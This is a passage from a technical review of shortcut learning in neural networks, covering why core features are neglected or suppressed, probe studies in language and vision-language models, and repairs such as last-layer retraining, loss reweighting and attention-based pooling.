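In the data that Deng and colleagues analyzed, the core feature always agrees with the label, but its signal in the input has strength β_c, much smaller than the shortcut's β_s. Their network applies a cubic function to each neuron's input. As a result, the better a neuron already matches a feature, the faster that match improves. If x is the match and A is a constant for the feature, its growth follows

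dx/dt = A · x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − A · x₀ · t),

where x₀ is the random match at the start. The match grows slowly and then explodes at time 1/(A · x₀).

Up to constants, A is at least β_s³(2λ − 1) for the shortcut and at most β_c³ for the core feature. If the shortcut's signal is twice as strong as the core feature's and λ is 0.95, its A is at least 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 times as large. If both features start with the same match, the core feature's match has grown by only about 16% when the shortcut's explodes. In the linear network, by contrast, the shortcut's lead stayed moderate.

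The explosion is only an approximation, because growth slows once the shortcut has reduced the error. The theorem covers training only up to about that point, when the network follows the shortcut on every example and its worst-group accuracy is zero. It leaves open whether the network later learns the core feature from the remaining error, the phase Qiu and colleagues studied. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a longer period and shows that a strong enough shortcut can continue to dominate when the network has to compute XOR.

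The growth formula also suggests why pretraining helps. The time at which a feature's match explodes depends on A multiplied by x₀, so a large initial match can compensate for a weak signal. In this example, the core feature would keep pace with the shortcut if its initial match were 7.2 times as large. A network pretrained on ImageNet already responds to birds, so it starts training on Waterbirds with a larger initial match for the core feature.

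### How other outputs can weaken a feature

Starvation explains why a feature fails to grow, but training can also shrink a feature that the network already represents. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied one way this happens, using a small autoencoder rather than a classifier with a shortcut. They first trained it to compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, so the features had to share space. They then trained it to output nearly zero for one feature, B, while still reconstructing the other 15.

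The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well the network distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In one set of networks, B and another feature occupied opposite directions in the compressed representation. With the encoder frozen, training lowered the AUROC of the output for B to 0.505. Restoring only the constant added to that output raised it to 0.815, so the encoder still carried a useful signal about B that the output had hidden.

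The result changed when the encoder could learn too. Samanta and colleagues unfroze the encoders of 30 networks with a silenced output and continued training in three ways.

| Further training | Size of B's input weights | Linear probe for B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present in some inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Other 15 outputs, B removed from inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
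| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's input weights, although the loss did not include B's output. B occurred independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared space acted as noise in their reconstructions. Shrinking B's input weights reduced that noise. The researchers proved that, if the rest of the network stays fixed, the extra loss grows with the square of the part of B's contribution that reaches the other outputs. Gradient descent then shrinks that part and leaves any remainder unchanged.

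The probe also got worse when B was absent from the inputs, although B's weights did not change. Training changed the weights of the other features, which could make B harder to separate from them.

Even in the second case, a nonlinear probe based on decision trees still reached an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the further training. Adding a little noise to the representation lowered this to 0.506. The representation therefore still contained a little information about B after training, but small disturbances removed it and a linear last layer could not use it.

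This mechanism fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that irrelevant colors and textures became less decodable after training. When a classifier needs only shape, reducing color can help if color interferes with its decision. The mechanism applies less directly to a core feature, because that feature helps predict the label. Interference should also matter less in a ResNet-50, whose last layer receives 2,048 numbers, than in a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers.

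### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features without following the gradients. They treat learning as data compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then the corrections needed where its predictions fall short. The total cost is

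bits for the model + N × average bits per label given the model.

A model based on the shortcut is cheap to describe but needs more corrections. A model based on the core feature costs more to describe but predicts better. The core feature becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

(extra bits for the core model) / (bits saved per label).

Suppose the core model predicts every label but takes 4,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut (an invented figure). With a correlation of 95%, the shortcut leaves 0.29 bits per label unexplained, as calculated earlier, so the core model becomes the better choice above about 14,000 images. At 99%, the threshold is about 50,000 images, and at 100%, the core model is never the better choice, however much data there is.

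To test this account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large, with two cues added to the images. Color was a simple shortcut, and a small watermark was a complex cue that revealed which of several sources an image came from. They estimated a model's complexity by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up how much the loss on new examples exceeded its final level. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

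They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which one feature became more important than another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all their settings. When color was less reliable, the networks switched to the digit's shape at a smaller dataset size. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

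More data did not always make the networks more robust. In the watermark experiments, the networks relied most on shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they learned to recognize the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better than shape did but would mislead them on images from a new source.

Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each feature by training networks on that feature in isolation, then used those costs to predict which feature a network would rely on when features competed. The high correlation therefore does not show that the theory can make this prediction from the data alone. The tests also measure only the networks' outputs, so they do not show whether the losing feature was suppressed or neglected.

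The account makes the failure in the XOR experiment less surprising, since 256 examples may be too few to justify a complex feature. It is also compatible with the result of Shah and colleagues. Learning their complex features would have saved at most about 11,500 bits over the 40,000 examples, and the extra bits needed to describe them may have exceeded that.

The effect of pretraining is also consistent with this account. If a network has already learned about birds from other photographs, a classifier that relies on the bird takes fewer additional bits to describe, so the network needs less data to switch from using the background to using the bird.

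## Features that language and vision-language models contain but do not use

The models in the last-layer experiments all end in a linear classifier that turns the representation into class scores and that a researcher can replace. This includes BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments, where DFR improved worst-group accuracy. A model that answers questions in words computes its answer through many nonlinear layers, so there are more ways that a feature present somewhere in the network can fail to affect the answer.

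Nearly all language and vision-language models are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and keep a vector of activations for each one. In every layer, *attention heads* copy information between positions, and further nonlinear steps process it. The model then scores every candidate for the next word using only the vector at the last position. This final step is linear, as in an image classifier, but a feature may have to pass through dozens of layers to reach it.

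A feature may never reach the last position because no attention head carries it there. It can also arrive in a form that later layers do not respond to, or contribute to the final scores but be outweighed by a larger term. In the first case, a probe at the last position fails, which looks like suppression even though a probe elsewhere in the network would succeed.

### Vision-language models and their encoders

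In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into vectors, a projector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model answers questions about the image. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with direct readouts of their own encoders. They paired each of four encoders with the language model Vicuna v1.5. Only the projector had been trained for each pairing, so the encoder's features were the same in the full model and the direct readout.

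In the matching tasks, one image has a marked reference point and a second image has four candidate points. For the direct readout, the researchers compared the encoder's vectors at these points and chose the candidate most similar to the reference, which required no training. They also gave the full model the same problem as a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a blank image. The table averages their results over the four encoders.

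| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in two views of a scene | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Choose the closer object | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Match artistic styles | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Find the different 3D object | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

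Except on artistic style, the full model's accuracy with and without the image differed by at most about 4 points. The model also chose each answer letter about as often in both cases.

To locate the failure, Fu and colleagues applied their readouts to the image vectors after the projector and after the layers of the language model. Accuracy mostly held, apart from sharp drops in the final layer, so the features survived through most of the language model. They also tried improving the prompt, but adding up to ten trainable vectors, tuned on 1,000 examples, helped only a little.

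They then fine-tuned one part of the model at a time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projector. Training the language model also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters. On the task of matching parts of similar objects, the original model would have had to change about 34% of its answers for each letter to appear as often as it should. Fine-tuning the language model reduced this to 8%, while fine-tuning either of the other parts raised it to 39%.

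This is evidence of neglect mainly because of the blank-image test. The readouts alone would show only that the features are decodable. They also have an easier task than the language model, because the researchers supply the locations of the points and compare the vectors, while the model has to find the points and make the comparison itself. As with the two bits in the XOR experiment, the information needed to work out the answer can be decodable when the answer is not.

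### Two places where a match gets lost

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) tested newer models separately for the information needed to work out the answer and for the answer itself. One probe used only the vector at the position where the model gives its answer. A second readout, like the one Fu and colleagues used, had access to the image vectors at the relevant points. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 25%.

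| Task | Model's answers | Probe at answer position | Readout at the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match identical squiggles | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 44% | 43% | 60% |

The model now matches points in two views of a scene fairly well, but the test items differ too much for an exact comparison with the older models' 22%. Its difficulties with object parts and squiggles have different causes.

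For object parts, the image vectors contain information that the probe at the answer position cannot recover. The model loses this information earlier, when it compares the images. Zhang identified small sets of attention heads (32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B) that link the second image to the first. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy on object parts by 25 to 28 points, so the image vectors must already have contained much of the necessary information.

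For squiggles, the correct match does reach the answer position, but the model often gives a different answer. A preference for certain letters does not explain this, because the probe was still 21.3 points ahead after Zhang corrected for it. (The perfect score in the last column means little, since the matching squiggles are identical down to the pixel.)

Zhang tested whether the model used what the probe had found by removing the directions the probe relied on, or by amplifying them up to fourfold. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Pushing the same vector toward a different letter changed about 3% to 4% of answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. Activity at that layer can therefore affect the output, but the signal the probe detects does not. This is evidence of neglect, at least for that copy of the information. The model usually matched points in two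 views of a scene correctly, and removing the probe's directions made no difference to that task either, so the model must reach those answers another way.

### A model that always answered yes

A language model's output scores can also contain information about the right answer that the model doesn't use when it responds. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The model answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half were valid. A linear probe on a middle layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

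If the model may answer only "YES" or "NO", its answer depends on the sign of one number,

m = u · h,

where h is the final vector and u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. This margin already separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margins lay about 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so every answer was "YES".

If valid conclusions had a margin of 5 and invalid ones a margin of 4, the model would accept both at a threshold of 0, but a threshold of 4.5 would make every answer correct. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The correction was not perfect because real margins overlap. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins back toward zero.

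This is a simple kind of neglect, in which a constant outweighs a useful signal in the final score, as may also have happened with the skin lesions. Only the gap between the margin's 0.887 and the probe's 0.964 represents information that the probe found and the margin lacked, and this gap shows only that the information can be decoded. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier studies may already be in the model's output scores. A probe should therefore have to beat those scores, not just the model's answers. They add that when a model writes its own answers, a classifier may not need the activations. In their tests on such answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

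### Facts that a probe can recognize

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did compare a probe with output scores. They collected about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three language models. If the correct answer was not among them, they added it. They measured knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

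The score could come from a linear probe on the model's activations or from its outputs. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

The probe gave a higher K than the best output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. A shifted threshold cannot explain the advantage, because adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change the ranking.

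In one example, Gemma had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. For about 7% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had never produced a correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

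This shows that a probe can decode the information, but not that the model ignores it. The probe reads activations that the model computes only after receiving both the question and a candidate answer. When the model has only the question, those activations don't exist yet, so it cannot be ignoring them. Similarly, a person may recognize a name without being able to recall it. Gekhman and colleagues also only compared rankings, and did not test whether changing the activations would change the model's answers.

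The probe can still be useful as an external tool for ranking the model's answers. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's default answer, to 23.7%.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

An experiment with biographies gives stronger evidence of neglect because the researchers changed the network's internal features and measured the effect on its decisions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

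The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. These features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature's activation to zero. They then read the texts that activated the 67 most influential features, judged 55 of these features irrelevant to profession, and removed them from the network. Many of the 55 concerned gender. The researchers did not need biographies of male nurses or female professors for this step.

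The table shows the results on test data in which gender and profession were independent.

| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

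Removing the features raised worst-group accuracy by 51.6 points without retraining. The original classifier must therefore have given profession some weight in the right direction, but gender outweighed it, which makes this a case of neglect. The test resembles replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with grey, except that it changes the network's internal features instead of the image.

Further training added 13 points, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. Refitting a last layer on equally skewed data normally does not help, but here the classifier had lost most of its access to the shortcut. The final network was 2.9 points behind the classifier trained on balanced data, which suggests that the representation contained nearly everything the task required.

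The information about professions probably came from Pythia's pretraining, just as most of the information about birds came from ImageNet. The result also depends on features that people can interpret. The researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons. When they used balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

### Debiasing can make a shortcut easier to decode

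Marks and colleagues reduced reliance on a shortcut by deleting it. Other methods change how a network trains, and these can instead make the shortcut more accessible in the network's representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" if the second sentence repeats part of the first. This fails for the pair "The lawyer who saw the judge slept" and "The judge slept".

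The debiasing methods train a weaker model to capture the shortcut and then reduce the main model's incentive to learn from examples that the weaker one gets right. One of them, debiased focal loss, gives each example the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weaker and the main model assign to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example counts for 0.01 if the weaker model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and for 0.64 if it gives it 0.2.

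Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut in the representation that enters BERT's classifier. They measured *compression*, the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without the representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to decode.

In MultiNLI, the most effective debiasing made the shortcut based on repeated parts of sentences easier to decode from BERT, even though the model relied on it less. Compression for this shortcut was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 after debiasing. Accuracy on sentence pairs where the shortcut fails was 6.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.6% after debiasing. Increasing γ also made the shortcut easier to decode.

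In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, more robust models tended to have a more decodable shortcut. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two debiasing methods improved robustness but made repeated words and phrases harder to decode than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The probes show only that the shortcut can be decoded. The evidence that it has less influence on the model comes from the sentence pairs where the shortcut fails. The shortcut may remain decodable while losing influence because a network has to detect a misleading cue to discount it. The last layer could then cancel the cue's effect, as in the earlier example with two neurons. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but they suggest that a more decodable bias is not necessarily harmful, because the same information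 may help the model generalize.

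## Which repair fits which failure

Neglect and suppression need different repairs, so a practitioner should first find out how much of the error each part of the network causes.

### A diagnostic procedure

The comparisons from earlier sections combine into one procedure. It requires held-out examples with group labels, some for fitting new last layers and others for testing them.

1. Measure the network's worst-group accuracy. If it is far below the accuracy on the majority groups, the network probably relies on the shortcut.
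2. Freeze the extractor, fit a new last layer to balanced groups as in DFR, and measure worst-group accuracy again.
3. Do the same with an untrained extractor, with one that has had only pretraining, and with one trained on the shortcut alone.
4. Train a network on the core feature alone, with the shortcut removed or made uninformative. Its accuracy estimates the best result to expect.
5. Compare the result of step 2 with those of steps 3 and 4.

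If the new last layer performs nearly as well as the core-only network, the problem was neglect, and the new layer fixes it. If it does no better than the untrained or shortcut-only extractor, the extractor has to change. If the result falls in between, probes on earlier layers can help locate where the network loses the feature.

The pretrained baseline mainly shows where the core feature came from. Last-layer retraining can still work when that baseline is high, as it is on Waterbirds. Sometimes the pretrained extractor scores higher than the trained one, as it did when Ye and colleagues changed 10% of the Waterbirds labels. In that case, the repair that takes the least compute is to return to the pretrained extractor and fit a last layer on it.

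The following numbers are hypothetical. They give worst-group accuracy on a task with two classes, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Hypothetical measurement | Neglect | Suppression | Mixing before the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| Same extractor, new last layer | 91% | 62% | 76% |
| Untrained extractor, new last layer | 60% | 68% | 58% |
| Pretrained extractor, new last layer | 74% | No pretraining | No pretraining |
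| Shortcut-only extractor, new last layer | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| Core-only network | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Probe on activations before pooling | Not needed | 63% | 90% |

In the neglect case, the new last layer recovers 46 of the 49 points separating the original network from the core-only one, so changing the extractor could add little more.

In the case of suppression, the new last layer gains even more, 52 points, but random guessing would have gained 40, because the original network followed the shortcut and scored far below chance. The new layer does about as well as one on the shortcut-only extractor and worse than one on the untrained extractor, so the original network's extractor needs further training.

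In the mixing case, the new last layer clearly beats the baselines but remains 16 points below the core-only network. A probe on the activations before *pooling* (averaging over image positions) reaches 90%, so the network computes the core feature and then loses part of it in pooling. This probe has many more inputs than the last layer, so it needs its own untrained baseline.

### Retraining the last layer with fewer group labels

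DFR requires the group of every example used to fit the last layer. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) uses the original network's errors as a substitute. It fits the new layer to held-out data that are as skewed as the training data, but gives the examples different weights. As Hill and colleagues present it, the weight of example i is

β_i · exp(−γ · p_i) / Σ_j β_j · exp(−γ · p_j),

where p_i is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label, and β_i is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The constant γ sets how strongly the method favors examples that the network gets wrong.

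Suppose 95 of the 100 held-out examples in a class are majority examples with p = 0.95, and 5 are minority examples with p = 0.10. With γ = 0, the minority examples have 5% of the class's total weight, and AFR amounts to class-balanced retraining. With γ = 3.5, each minority example weighs about 20 times as much as a majority example, so the two groups have nearly equal weight. With γ = 4, the minority's share rises to 61%. AFR thus balances the groups without group labels, and Hill and colleagues attribute its success to this balancing. The formula would also give a large weight to a mislabelled example, since the network is likely to predict a different label for it.

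*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares published results in which AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 68.7% on CivilComments, or 2.5, 6.3 and 1.4 points below DFR's. AFR still used group labels from the validation set to choose its settings, but not to fit the last layer.

SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), a method by LaBonte and colleagues, selects held-out examples on which the network and an earlier version of it disagree. Finding these disagreements requires no labels, so only the selected examples need class labels. SELF scores 83.9% on CelebA, close to AFR's result. Both methods assume that the network's errors, or its disagreements with the earlier version, are concentrated in the minority groups. If they mostly reflect blurry or unusual images, neither method will do much to balance the groups.

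### How much weight a rare class needs

Another way to correct an imbalance is to multiply the loss on rare examples by a constant. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this ratio is too small when there are few examples relative to the size of the representation.

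Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of the class sizes, and δ the number of entries in the representation divided by the number of examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), provided that δ < 2π.

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight that makes the errors equal is 4 + 3 · 0.2/0.2 = 7. If δ is 0.4 or more in this example, no finite weight makes them equal. With unlimited data, δ approaches 0 and the formula gives the usual ratio.

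The alternative is to discard examples of the common class until both classes are the same size. Here that would remove 60% of the data and raise δ from 0.2 to 0.5. If each class is normally distributed with its center two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centers, the theory predicts an error of 5.5% with the optimal weight and 9.1% after discarding.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs from CelebA, where 21% of people had straight hair. They counted only the three directions that account for 99% of the variance in the representation. With 20 retraining images, the formula raised the weight from about 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the two weights were almost the same, and neither performed best.

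The formula assumes a squared loss and applies to two classes, so it does not directly give weights for the four groups in Waterbirds. It also supports weighting data over discarding it, which seems to conflict with earlier CelebA results from Kirichenko and colleagues, where DFR's equal-sized groups gave much higher worst-group accuracy than drawing from each group equally often. But DFR also averages ten classifiers fitted to different samples, which recovers some of the discarded information.

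### The costs of last-layer retraining

DFR works best with held-out images, which the extractor has not fitted. Wang and colleagues trained new last layers on the same extractor, using balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images, compared with 87.6% and 89.4% on CelebA. The smallest training group has only 56 images in Waterbirds but 1,387 in CelebA, which probably explains much of why the gap is larger on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found a much smaller drop on Waterbirds when they used training images, so the drop also depends on how the extractor and last layer are trained.

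Balancing the data also requires knowing what the shortcut is. Balancing bird types across backgrounds doesn't correct for a second cue, such as a photographer's watermark, unless that cue happens to be balanced too. AFR and SELF can fit a last layer without knowing the shortcut, but checking the result still requires examples on which the shortcut fails.

A network may still rely somewhat on a shortcut after retraining, even when the shortcut is known. Kirichenko and colleagues placed objects from ImageNet-9 on backgrounds from other classes. A classifier fitted to ordinary photographs predicted the background's class for 14.8% of these images, and one fitted to images with random backgrounds still did so for 11.2%.

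The loss of average accuracy depends on the images used for retraining. On Waterbirds, retraining lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points with validation images but only 1.1 points with balanced training images. In exchange for the extra 2.8-point loss, worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points higher with the validation images. Which set is better depends on how often the shortcut will fail in use.

### Retraining more than the last layer

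A small balanced dataset can improve the last layer, which raises the question of whether retraining the whole network on it would work better. The table gives the full results of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Kirichenko and colleagues reset more and more of an ERM network and retrained it on balanced validation images. The last row comes from a separate test, in which they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on these images alone.

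| Part trained on balanced images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

Most of the drop from 93.1% to 35.6% came from losing the old weights, not from letting the extractor change. Resetting every layer discards what the network learned from ImageNet and the Waterbirds training set, and a few hundred images cannot replace it. When all the layers could change but started from ImageNet weights, accuracy was 89.3%. The drop therefore does not show that representations never need repair.

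The extractor in this experiment also had few flaws, since a new last layer was enough to reach 93.1%. The ablation therefore cannot show what would happen with an extractor that lacks the core feature, such as the one trained on perfectly correlated digits and photographs. The amount of data matters too, since training a whole network worked far better for shape bias with 1.2 million stylized images.

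Fine-tuning the existing weights is therefore the more sensible first attempt at repairing a damaged extractor, unless there is enough suitable data to train a network from scratch.

### Changing how the network pools features

Pooling can mix the core feature with the shortcut even if the network detects them in different places. Suppose one neuron responds to a digit, z_s, in the top half of an image and to a photograph, z_c, in the bottom half. Both values are +1 or −1. The last layer receives only the average,

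(z_s + z_c) / 2,

which is 0 whenever the two conflict. In those images, this neuron tells the last layer nothing about the photograph.

Chew and Wang found this kind of mixing in a network trained on such images. Many neurons responded to both halves, but at most individual positions, a neuron's activation depended almost entirely on one half. They therefore developed *Deep Attention Reweighting* (DAR), which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If A_j(p) is neuron j's activation at position p, the last layer now receives

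h_j = Σ_p a_j(p) · A_j(p),

where a small attention module calculates the weights a_j(p) from the activations themselves. In the example, a weight of 0 on the top half and 1 on the bottom half gives z_c exactly. The weights have to depend on the image because the core feature is not always in the same place. Chew and Wang keep the convolutional layers frozen and train only the attention module and the last layer, using a small balanced dataset.

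In the replacement test described earlier, the photograph accounted for 81.6% of the change in the output after DFR and 95.2% after DAR, almost the same as for a network trained with an uninformative digit. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the last layer raised the share only to 85.7%, even though it adjusts more weights than DAR does, so DAR's improvement does not come simply from having more trainable weights.

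The gains in accuracy were smaller. DAR beat DFR on minority groups by 1.2 to 4.0 points across six image datasets, using ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights. For the digits and photographs, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 79.0%. Removing the digit's influence does not make the network better at recognizing a difficult photograph.

On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.6%, but group DRO, which trains the whole network, reached 76.7%. Without pretraining, the extractor seems to be the main limit on accuracy there. DAR also gave no clear advantage over DFR on colored digits, where color and shape occupy the same pixels, so no choice of positions can separate them.

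Repairs to the extractor and to the pooling can complement each other. When Chew and Wang trained the extractor with spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores described earlier, both DFR and DAR performed better on a dataset of animal photographs, and DAR still outperformed DFR.

### Making a network learn the harder feature

For a suppressed feature, the simplest repair is better training data. In the Dominoes experiments, one conflicting image in a hundred was enough for a network to learn cars and trucks well. If no such images are available, the training method has to make the network learn more than the shortcut, and often no one knows which feature the shortcut is.

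#### Reconstructing the representation

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues argue that a representation may contain many copies of an easy feature but few of a harder one. They add a penalty that is small only if the representation can be reconstructed from the class scores. Scores that reflected only the shortcut would not allow this reconstruction, so the last layer has to use more features. They first train the last layer with this penalty, then freeze it and fine-tune the feature extractor.

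The method improved accuracy by up to 15% on partly synthetic datasets whose test data differed sharply from the training data. The first-stage penalty can only favor features already in the representation, so the method seems better suited to a weak core feature than to a missing one.

#### Removing easy features early

The *feature sieve* removes easy features from a network's early layers so that the later layers have to learn others. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach a small extra classifier to an early layer and train it to predict the labels. Because it sits so early in the network, it can use only features that are easy to compute. At intervals, they adjust the early layers so that its predictions no longer favor any class.

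The sieve gave a relative improvement of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them. It needs no labels for the shortcut, but it assumes that the easy features are the misleading ones. If the core feature is also easy, the sieve may remove it.

#### Collecting features over several rounds

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, train networks in several rounds, setting up each new round so that the features from earlier rounds no longer help. They then train a single network to reproduce what all of these networks do, so that its representation includes all their features. Starting from this representation helped all six robustness methods they tested on colored digits.

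Yunis objects that the method keeps removing examples from the training set, so later rounds have less and less data. This would be a particular problem with a perfect shortcut, since the first network would leave no errors for the next one to learn from.

#### Blocking directions in the weights

Yunis instead keeps all the examples and restricts the weights. After each round of training, a *singular value decomposition* writes every weight matrix as

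W = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ.

Each term responds to one direction in the layer's input, v_i, and produces one direction in its output, u_i, with strength σ_i. Yunis assumes that the strongest terms correspond to the features the network relies on most, and stores the top three input directions as columns of a matrix V. The next network starts from new random weights, and each gradient G is replaced by

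G · (I − V · Vᵀ).

If V contains only the direction (1, 0), for example, the projection sets the first column of the gradient to zero, so the layer can learn only from its second input. Yunis applies the same projection to the weights and adds more directions to V after every round.

The test used the original combination of digits, cars and trucks. In the first rounds, swapping cars for trucks had almost no effect on the network's answers. In later rounds, swapping them caused errors on more than 60% of the images. The first layer's strongest directions also changed, from detecting whole digits to detecting finer and finer curves, and eventually patterns in the photograph. Flattening each weight matrix into one long vector and blocking that vector's direction instead did not work.

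The evidence that the representation improved is weaker. The probe scored 65.1% on networks from early rounds and only 69.3% on those from late rounds, where the standard deviation was 3.9 points. Overall validation error also rose, because the later networks could no longer use the digit, which was a reliable feature in that data.

The method did not work well on a larger scale. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and probed their combined representations on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% for networks with blocked directions and 29.8% for ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the networks with blocked directions had learned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalizing similarity between the networks' representations raised accuracy to 35.7%. In language modeling, however, neither this penalty nor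 several alternatives clearly improved on ordinary groups of networks.

### Comparing extractors after repair

A new training method can raise worst-group accuracy by improving the extractor, the last layer or both. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of their method, ProME, both before and after fitting a new last layer, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

In the first stage, they train a network briefly and calculate a margin for every training image,

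cos(h, μ_own) − cos(h, μ_other),

where h is the image's representation and μ_own and μ_other are the average representations of its own class and the other class. Images in which the shortcut conflicts with the label tend to have low margins. The researchers split the training set at the median margin and continue training with a penalty on differences between the two halves, such as a difference in average loss. This stage needs no group labels for the training images.

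The second stage freezes several saved versions of the extractor and fits a balanced last layer to each, using validation images with group labels. It then keeps the pair of extractor and last layer with the best worst-group accuracy on those images.

The table shows how variants of the first stage affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| First stage | Before new last layer | After new last layer |
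|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by margins from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The variants differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was replaced and by 1.25 points afterward, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalty added about 6 points before the second stage and nothing after it. On CivilComments, with a shorter training schedule, the range across variants shrank from 9.98 points to 0.34. The first-stage choices therefore mostly affected the original classifier and had little effect on how well a linear layer could use the representation.

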